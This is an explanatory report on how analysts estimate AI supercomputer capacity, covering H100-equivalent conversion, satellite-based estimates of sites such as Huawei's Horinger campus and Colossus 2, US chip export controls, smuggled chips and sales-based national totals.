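# How hidden and smuggled chips affect estimates of AI supercomputer capacity

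## What compute estimates count and what they can miss

An AI supercomputer is a large set of AI chips at one site, networked to train or run AI models. The biggest hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much electricity as a city. Few owners publish an inventory, so almost every public figure for the computing power ("compute") of a site, company or country is an estimate. Analysts build these estimates from satellite images, chip sales, customs records and company statements. The estimates miss some chips, including some that owners hold lawfully but don't disclose and others that are smuggled across borders. China's compute is the hardest to estimate, because since 2022 the United States has restricted which chips Chinese firms may buy, and many owners there have reasons not to disclose what they hold.

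The boundary between one AI supercomputer and the next is partly a matter of convention. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) counted a system if its chips were on one continuous campus and together reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They rejected a single-building rule because it would split machines that span several halls. They also rejected a rule that would count any chips able to train a large model together, regardless of distance, because public reports almost never describe the links between sites. As a result, the dataset cannot show a combined machine that spans several campuses, although Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models this way.

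Governments care about AI supercomputers because compute is the ingredient of AI progress that outsiders can count most accurately. By the figures that Pilz and colleagues use, the computing power behind notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and most of the growth came from larger machines. A government with good data could judge how competitive its AI industry is, plan its electricity grid, or one day check whether another state is keeping an agreement. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that chips deserve more attention than test scores because Chinese models would soon match American ones, while American firms would still own far more chips, and better ones. Rankings of supercomputers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven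 months since August 2024.

### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips misleads, because one chip can do many times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert every type into H100-equivalents (H100e). One unit is the peak 8-bit performance of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of what the main chip designers have sold, sets out the rule: divide the number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiply by the quantity of chips. ("Dense" leaves out the extra speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros.)

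The Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, counts as about 0.77 H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, converts 650,000 of them into about 499,000 H100e. Some conversions use 0.76 instead, but the difference is far smaller than the error in any chip count. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100e. A site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs therefore has about 77,000 H100e, the same as a site with roughly 31,000 B200s.

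Converting chip counts into computing power also changes comparisons between countries. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on new import data. The gap arises because many of China's chips are weaker models.

An H100e figure reflects only performance on paper. In use, a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or other chips, and its utilisation (the share of peak performance it achieves) can be well below 100%. Poor networking lowers utilisation and lengthens training runs, as Pilz and colleagues note, though an owner can usually fix the network for 10–20% of the machine's cost. Bad software is harder to fix. AMD's MI300X has better specifications than the H100, but analysts at SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training. Chinese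 chips may have the same problem because they lack software as mature as CUDA, the layer that programmers use on Nvidia's chips.

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reported that the 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance in tests of inference, which means running a finished model. On paper, the figure is 77%. The 910C's 8-bit rating is for integers, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the chip does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains its models. DeepSeek has had to convert its models before running them on the chip.

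The H100-equivalent (H100e), by contrast, understates what Nvidia's H20 can do on some tasks. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, giving it about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but very fast memory. Pilz and colleagues report that it performs about as well as an H100 on some inference work. ChinaTalk converts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought into 224,000 H100e, which is a fair value for training but about seven times too low for those inference tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of the group's hardware research, includes an Inference Performance Index from November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Corrections of this size probably wouldn't erase a tenfold gap between two sites, but they might erase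 a 30% gap.

Official Chinese totals are also easy to misread because they use other number formats. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the national total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops at 16 bits (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), while *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites an official target of 300 exaflops for 2025 at 32 bits. A chip's speed roughly doubles when the numbers it handles are half as long. The 788 exaflops therefore correspond to nearly 1,600 at 8 bits, and omitting this conversion would halve the estimate. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the official total is equivalent to about 800,000 H100e.

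### Sites, companies and countries

The company with the largest AI supercomputer may not have the most compute overall. In Epoch AI's ranking, Meta's Prometheus became the largest single site on record in late May 2026, with about 760,000 H100e. Google's largest operating site, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000. But the thirteen Google sites then operating in the ranking totaled about 1.6 million H100e, compared with about 930,000 for Meta's two. The size of the largest site is a better guide to a company's capacity for a single giant training run, which is easiest on one campus, whereas serving customers can draw on all of a company's sites.

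Company totals also depend on whether the analyst counts the chips a firm owns or the chips it uses. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, which held the record for part of 2026, and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, the largest site by November 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection also use it. Epoch AI keeps two datasets for this reason. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers ownership, with Chinese customers as a single group, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers use. Adding an owner's total to its tenant's would count many chips twice.

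National totals also depend on whether they count the chips located in a country or the chips its firms can use. Epoch AI counts by location, and estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms can use 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval (a range the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In the central estimate, only about 1.8 million of those are in China, and Chinese firms have remote access to the other million over a network. Two analysts could therefore agree about every chip and still publish totals for "China's compute" in which one is more than 50% larger than the other.

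Neither total measures what a government controls. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish what a country's firms do from what happens on its territory, and write that neither connection alone establishes government control. They also find that the two can differ widely. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one.

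Planned capacity is often listed alongside capacity that is already running. Meta's Hyperion site will have about 5 million H100e when complete, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which would be far more than anything now in operation. In April 2026 it had none, and Epoch AI expected the first phase to open in January 2028. Epoch AI also counts delivered chips once they are ready for installation, though an owner may need more time to bring them online.

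The stock of compute at one date also differs from the amount added in a year. The US share was 72% of all compute since 2022 but 78% of what buyers acquired in the first half of 2026, so the stock figure lags behind the trend. Comparisons of chipmakers usually cover a year's output. Epoch AI, for example, expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much compute Chinese firms have, because they also buy Nvidia chips and still hold the chips they bought in earlier years.

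### How an estimate goes wrong

Most of the capacity missing from lists of AI supercomputers worldwide is probably legal but unannounced. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset of several hundred systems covered only 10–20% of total capacity in early 2025. Companies tend to publicise their largest system and keep details of the others from rivals. Coverage ranged from 43% of Meta's chips to none of Apple's. Chinese owners have another reason for secrecy, because around 2020 the US often imposed trade restrictions on organisations after they announced a new supercomputer. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the best-known public ranking. The dataset captured about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

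Federal Reserve staff (2026), who worked from Epoch AI's data, therefore treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The comparison with the United States may still be accurate, because the ratio between the two countries' totals is right if both are too low by the same factor. Pilz and colleagues found similar overall coverage for the two countries.

Smuggled chips are fewer, but they distort the ratio directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e of smuggled chips reached China by the end of 2025. Nvidia sold these chips, so a world total based on sales figures already includes them, but national totals can be wrong. If a chip was recorded as going to Malaysia but went to China, Malaysia's total is too high and China's is too low.

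Front companies hide the real buyer. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of hardware to an intermediary that, according to the indictment, could not have stored or used what it ordered. Every document in such a chain can show a genuine sale and delivery, so an analyst who relies on those documents will credit the chips to the wrong owner. A front company can also hide who is behind a data centre when no chips have been smuggled across a border, which makes the totals wrong for companies but not for countries.

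An analyst can correctly estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images without knowing who is renting its chips. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because they never enter China and because US rules generally permitted such rentals in April 2026, before the November 2026 rule on remote access. Rented chips are the largest category in the ChinaTalk tally, and the one its author trusts least.

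Some errors make the total too high. Companies announce a project's final size but stay vague about its stages, or advertise "thousands" of chips without giving a number. Pilz and colleagues set aside 113 planned systems and 92 possible duplicates from their full dataset of 825 entries. They also found Chinese computing zones that published one total for several separate campuses, which can make a group of mid-sized data centres look like one very large machine. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have worn out, though the effect on the total is likely to be small because sales are growing so fast.

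### The US chip controls

Whether a chip in China counts as smuggled depends on when it arrived, because the list of controlled chips (those that need a US government licence to go to a given country or buyer) has changed several times. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to sell the company goods covered by US export rules. In October 2022 the department went beyond named companies and restricted sales to China of any chip above set levels of arithmetic speed and network bandwidth.

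Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were roughly as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers lawfully bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year. The H100e unit doesn't account for connection speed, so an H800 counts as a full H100. New rules in October 2023 set stricter limits on arithmetic speed and ended sales of both chips.

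The H20 followed, and China could buy it freely until April 2025, when the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, and Beijing then limited H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI. Whether US rules restricted an H20 shipment in 2025 therefore depended on its date.

From December 2025 the US government allowed sales of the H200 to China. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H200 exceeds the thresholds in the export rules almost tenfold. It has the same processor as the H100 with more and better memory, so it counts as about one H100e. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s in 2026. Those chips would provide about 3 million H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the compute Chinese firms could use and nearly twice the top of Epoch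 AI's range for smuggling. A change in the rules could therefore change China's total more than all the smuggling to date.

Permission to export chips does not guarantee delivery, though. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because their regulatory status seemed unresolved. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that the exporter must show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. In early December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described US policy as undecided between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls more strictly.

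US law separates export controls from sanctions, though people often call all these measures sanctions, and Pilz and colleagues use the word for additions to the Entity List. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need a licence for which destination, user or purpose. Sanctions in the strict sense apply to people, organisations or whole countries. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most of them, and it can freeze a target's assets and forbid Americans almost any dealings with it. The Entity List is an export control, even though it names organisations. An American firm may still buy from a listed company, or sell it things that the export rules do not cover.

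Whether a chip is "illegal" depends on how and when it was obtained, and under whose law. A Chinese firm that bought A100s in 2021 owns them lawfully. Epoch AI notes that selling controlled chips inside China is not an offence there, which is why a fairly open market in them exists. The breach of US law happens when the chips are smuggled into the country. Under the rules of April 2026, renting chips located abroad to a Chinese customer did not count as exporting them, though the cloud provider still had to check the customer's name against the sanctions lists.

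## How the capacity of one site is estimated from outside

Analysts cannot distinguish smuggled chips from lawful ones in satellite images, because both are indoors. The most useful thing the images show at a data centre is the cooling equipment outside. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity limits how much computing the site can do. From that limit, an analyst can estimate the site's IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. The analyst then converts IT power into a number of chips, and that number into H100e.

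Few groups publish their methods for estimating a site's capacity from outside. SemiAnalysis sells its model to clients, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for each step and lists most of the known errors.

### Finding the site and sizing its coolers

Analysts at Epoch AI get their leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show a fan, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared. To count fans, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

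Cooling units, rows of backup generators beside the building and a substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, which can have the same outline. In China the substation is often in a building of its own, with only the cables visible. Applications for local permits to run diesel generators also help, since they usually list the number and size of the generators. How much local governments publish varies within the United States and even more between countries.

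The main error at this stage is leaving sites out. Epoch AI estimated in early December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Analysts can easily overlook sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them even when analysts know where they are.

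For other sites, the analyst identifies the type of cooler and measures it. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans, while a cooling tower, which evaporates water, has a few very large ones. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relationship between how much heat a unit can remove and features visible in images, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow in the site's permit converts to about 212 MW.

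Few checks come out that well. The same cooler can remove more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it, and according to product specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not yet found an error that large from this cause, but it has made a worse one by misidentifying equipment. Its analysts applied the cooling-tower formula to air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. They noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed one that inflated a site's estimated capacity by a third.

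### From heat to IT power

Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the total cooling capacity is somewhat larger than the IT power. The formula divides by a "cooling overhead" to correct for this:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A second ratio, peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), converts IT power into the power of the whole facility:

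Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. A company that advertises "one gigawatt" without saying which kind of power it means might therefore have only about 710 MW for its computers.

Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is probably a little optimistic for unfamiliar sites, because the analysts tuned the model on some of the same reference data and most of the sites in the database are American. Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, estimates of each building's total facility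 power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Others have described the method as much rougher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. The paper, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's database, treats such results as approximations because an image can't show how fast a fan is turning.

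Capacity also differs from use. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it covers use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A finished building may have no servers in it, so analysts have to look for signs that it is operating. If they find none, they commonly assume that it starts operating three months after construction ends.

### From IT power to H100e

The next formula turns megawatts into chips:

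Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside those servers. For servers other than Nvidia's, the group uses 1.74 for the two combined. The last step is the usual conversion to H100e, with the H100's 8-bit speed as the divisor:

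H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed, and analysts can then calculate IT power from the chip count rather than the reverse. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* rates this method as more reliable than the cooling model.

Usually, though, the analyst has to infer the chip, and Epoch AI does this from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft building from the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for what xAI and Amazon own come partly from its analysis of their sites, so to avoid circular reasoning it has to leave those figures out when it infers a site's chips from what its owner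 has.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Estimating the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, required all of these steps. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer coolers than the other two. In the images, one building there has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has none. Cottier and Bye left this zone out because modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, and so need more cooling. The remaining four buildings, two in the west and two in the south, have enough coolers for a total of 286 MW of IT power.

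Three of the four buildings appear to be running. In one image, water vapour hangs above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images around them because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Parked cars are weaker evidence. In March 2026 one southern building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible, so Epoch AI didn't count it until May. An official acceptance filing for the fourth building was completed in September 2026, and Epoch AI allows three more months for the owner to install servers.

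The four buildings could support 286 MW if they were full. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's running record of the site, multiplies this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. All four buildings would then draw about 216 MW, and the three in operation draw 170 MW.

| Date | Building added | IT power so far (MW) | H100e so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 (west) | 42 | 19,000 |
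| May 2026 | Building 4 (south) | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 (south) | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 (west) | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 (south) | 351 | 141,000 |

The 76% is an average for a whole district, so Huawei's own halls could be fuller or emptier than its neighbours'. If every rack in the three operating buildings were full, the buildings would draw about 224 MW and hold about 107,000 H100e.

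Cottier and Bye estimated which generation of chip each building holds by assuming that a chip starts work four months after its sale, to allow for delivery and installation. Building 1 opened in June 2025, so its chips would have been sold around February, when Huawei was still selling the older Ascend 910B alongside the 910C. The southern buildings opened in May and August 2026, so their chips would have been sold in January and April, and Cottier and Bye assumed they were all 910Cs. They estimated a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which works out to roughly 1,500 watts of IT power per chip.

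An error in the lag would have little effect on the estimate for Horinger, because it would mainly change the assumed mix of chips in Building 1, which has a quarter of the operating power. At a site that opened while its owner was switching from Nvidia's H100 to the B200, an error of a few months could more than double the computing power assigned to each chip.

At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000. Cottier and Bye compared the number of 910Cs with their estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have taken about 11% of those. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but half or twice as much would have looked plausible too, so the check could only have caught a large error.

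The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Errors in IT power can explain only part of that width. If 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 90% should be within a factor of 1.54, which would give a range of about 53,000 to 125,000. The rest of the width presumably reflects uncertainty about the chips and how full the racks are.

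Horinger is probably among the largest AI sites in China. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it: another Huawei campus at Wuhu and the data centre company VNET's campus in Ulanqab.

### Colossus 2 and the claimed gigawatt

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW of IT power. That was about 14 times Horinger's compute on less than six times its operating power. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW, which lowers Horinger's share of the larger site's compute from 7% to about 5.5%. According to *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI compute* (Winer, 2026), the new estimate comes from images taken on 28 October, when three buildings were operating.

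The evidence is much better for Colossus 2 than for Horinger, because SpaceX disclosed chip numbers when it registered to sell shares to the public. Its filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and a further phase of at least 220,000 GB300s with more than 400 MW. (The GB200 and GB300 are server versions of the B200 and B300.) Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers and multiplies it by the IT overhead of 1.14, so the first cluster's 210 MW becomes 239 MW. The three phases add up to 440,000 chips at about 2.5 H100e each, or 1,112,000 H100e.

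Even the company's chip count is ambiguous. One GB200 contains two B200 chips, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 220,000 chips. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean single chips. The power figure supports that reading here, since 210 MW divided by 110,000 chips is about 1.9 kilowatts each, a reasonable amount for one B200 and its share of the server.

Because the chip count comes from the company, the satellite images are mainly used to date each phase and check the count. In June 2026, the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough gas turbines for about 900 MW. Both figures are slightly below the published 946 MW but well within the method's usual error. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, separately counted about 59 turbines in mid-May, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. At the time, Colossus 2 had no power from the local utility, so the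 whole site could use no more power than the turbines supplied.

The cooling method had already worked well there. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site in August 2025. They put the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW and concluded that it was enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX's filing gave the same number the following year. Their estimate was accurate partly because they assumed the right chip.

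In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, which his company xAI was building, was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world to exceed the 1 GW threshold*. The site was supposed to have 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. But the satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

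Epoch AI published a statement on 19 January, which 3DTested's copy of the article reproduces. Epoch accepted that Colossus 2 was operating but said the site had too little cooling for that many chips running at full load, even in winter, when cold air makes cooling easier. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. xAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The arithmetic strongly supports Epoch AI's estimate over Musk's claim. The first cluster needed about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, so 550,000 chips would need about 1.2 GW, and 350 MW of cooling could support 160,000 at most. Confusion between IT power and total facility power can't explain the difference, because even with a peak PUE of 1.4 the whole site would have drawn less than 500 MW. Musk may have been describing the site's planned capacity. Epoch AI's later timeline puts the site even further below the claim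 in January, at 239 MW of IT power, because the large new array of coolers visible that month was not yet complete. The timeline gives 490 MW for April.

Total facility power probably passed a gigawatt between early April and mid-June, which fits the forecast of May. IT power passed a gigawatt later in the year. But in November 2025, Epoch AI had predicted that total facility power would reach a gigawatt in February, so its forecasts deserve less trust than its estimates of what has already been built.

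Developers elsewhere have also announced construction progress before it happened. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from earlier that month that showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

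On 6 December 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2's 1,246 MW would roughly double within about 30 days. According to Winer, Musk did not say which buildings would provide the extra power, and Epoch AI was projecting 1,776 MW for the first quarter of 2027. New coolers on the scale that Musk's figure requires would be easy to see.

### The chips that no image shows

Satellite images can resolve disagreements about a site's power, but they are much less useful for identifying the type of chip. Chip type makes a large difference to the capacity estimate, as the compute per megawatt at five sites shows.

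| Site | Chips in the estimate | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (August 2026) | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 | 108,000 | 490 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C, 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

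The figures for the older Memphis site come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and those for Ulanqab from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Compute per megawatt differs by a factor of about 2.5 between the top and bottom rows, well beyond the factor of 1.4 that covers most errors in power estimates. Chip type can even change the order of the largest American sites. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less compute. Newer chips also do more with each megawatt, so the record for a single site's compute has doubled every seven months while the record for power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

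Huawei's chips provide the least computing capacity per megawatt because their performance is much lower than other chips' but their power use is not proportionately lower. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the 910C at about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, while Epoch AI's figures imply that it needs about 70% as much IT power. The next generation may not improve this ratio at Horinger. Epoch AI assumes that Building 6 will use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and the building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt.

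Horinger would have less capacity than Colossus 2 even if it held the same chips. At 1,175 H100e per megawatt, its full 286 MW would provide about 336,000 H100e, or some 30% of Colossus 2's total in August. That figure assumes that all four buildings are running with every rack full. On the 170 MW that Epoch AI thinks is in operation, the same chips would provide about 200,000 H100e, or 18%. Nothing in the images or documents suggests that Horinger has such chips.

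Horinger's chips are probably Huawei's own, since Huawei makes AI chips and, being on the US Entity List, cannot easily buy American ones. Its documents also describe the campus as having "hypernode" servers for training and running large models. Epoch AI seems confident that the chips are Huawei's, since even the lower hypothetical figure of 200,000 H100e is well above the top of its 90% interval.

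The case for Huawei chips is weaker at the VNET campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as only a speculative owner and user of the chips there, and infers that they are 910Cs from which chips were available and how efficient they were. If the campus ran on Blackwell chips, its 221 MW would provide about 260,000 H100e instead of 108,000, and its coolers, generators and substation could look the same. Smuggled chips in a known building would therefore make the estimate of its compute far too low, even though the estimate of its power would be correct.

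Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised this objection in 2024, arguing that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images can't show the chips, but says pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal where the rows of racks will stand, which would help to estimate their number. The thermal camera on HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat sources 3.5 metres across, so it might distinguish a full hall from a half-empty one. Nvidia and Huawei servers giving off the same amount of heat would still look much alike, so an analyst needs records of who bought which chips to tell them apart.

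## How a country's chips are counted from sales and factory output

Analysts can estimate a country's total AI supercomputer capacity either by adding up the known machines there or by starting from chipmakers' sales and working out who bought the chips. Adding up known machines misses any that nobody has reported. Sales figures include the chips in those machines, because the chipmaker still reports the revenue, but analysts may assign them to the wrong country.

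### Adding up known machines

Pilz and colleagues used the first method, searching company announcements, the Top500 list and records of AI models. They found about 500 machines that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. After adding older machines and removing unsuitable entries, they had 470 to compare. The United States had about 75% of the total 16-bit performance in March 2025, and China had about 15%.

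Measured in H100e, the same machines total about 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, so the American lead grows from about five times to nearly eight. The choice of unit probably explains most of this increase. Many Chinese announcements give a total speed without naming the chip, and a system with only a 16-bit figure can be counted at half its true H100e.

To estimate how much they had missed, Pilz and colleagues compared their list with outside figures of several kinds.

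| Outside figure | Share that the list covers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s made by the end of 2024 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100s | 8–16% |
| Google's own chips | under 4% |
| Nvidia A800s and H800s, made for China | under 1.5% |
| Chips that eight large companies reportedly owned | 14–16% |
| China's total 16-bit computing power, 2020–2024 | 10–20% |
| Machines behind the 25 largest known training runs | about half |

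The outside figures are also rough. Estimates of how many H100s Nvidia had made ranged from 2.5 million to 4.5 million, which is why the range in the first row is so wide. The last row looks best, probably because developers tend to talk about the machines behind their best-known models.

The figures for China seem inconsistent. The list includes about 8,000 of the 310,000 recent Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned and none of Tencent's 230,000, yet it covers 10–20% of the national computing power total published by IDC, a market research firm. Pilz and colleagues point out that many Chinese systems on their list have a reported speed but no known chip type, so they count towards the list's total computing power for China but not towards any count of chips. IDC's total also includes computing power outside large AI machines, so the list's coverage of Chinese AI supercomputers is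 probably a little higher.

Coverage of both countries is somewhere between 10% and 20%, which leaves room for a large error in the ratio between them:

True US lead = US lead on the list × (share of Chinese capacity listed ÷ share of US capacity listed)

The United States leads China by about five to one on the list. If the list covers 20% of Chinese capacity and 10% of American capacity, the true lead is ten to one. If it covers 10% of Chinese capacity and 20% of American capacity, the true lead is two and a half to one.

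Changes in the list's coverage can also look like trends. China's share on the list rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%, and Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak really happened. Because the list has so few machines, finding one more can change a country's share. Adding a machine with the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus (81,000 H100e) would have increased China's March 2025 total by nearly three quarters. The list also omits 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned, because Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place.

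### Working back from sales

A sales-based count doesn't depend on anyone finding the building. For most chips from Nvidia, Epoch AI uses this calculation, quarter by quarter:

Number of chips = revenue from AI chips × that model's share of the revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its computing revenue separately from its networking revenue. Epoch AI subtracts the few per cent of computing revenue that comes from software and cloud services. It estimates each chip model's share mainly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

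Nvidia's H20 sales, for example, can be estimated from its revenue. Its computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. Dividing by an average price of about $12,200 gives 1.1 million chips, or roughly 160,000 H100e. Analysts cited by Reuters had put H20 shipments in 2024 at about 1 million. The average price is the weakest part of this estimate. At $10,000 per chip, the result would be 1.3 million chips, and at $15,000 it would be about 900,000.

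The larger totals can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. That is close for an outside estimate, but the gap of 500,000 Blackwells is equivalent to more than a million H100e, at 2.5 H100e each.

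Other American companies disclose less. Google buys its chips through the designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue to estimate what Google paid, then estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its parts. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first estimated how many chips were at two large sites and what share of Amazon's total they made up. This gave a total of 2.5 million chips, which it published in January 2026. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, an overcount of about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI now relies on Amazon's number.

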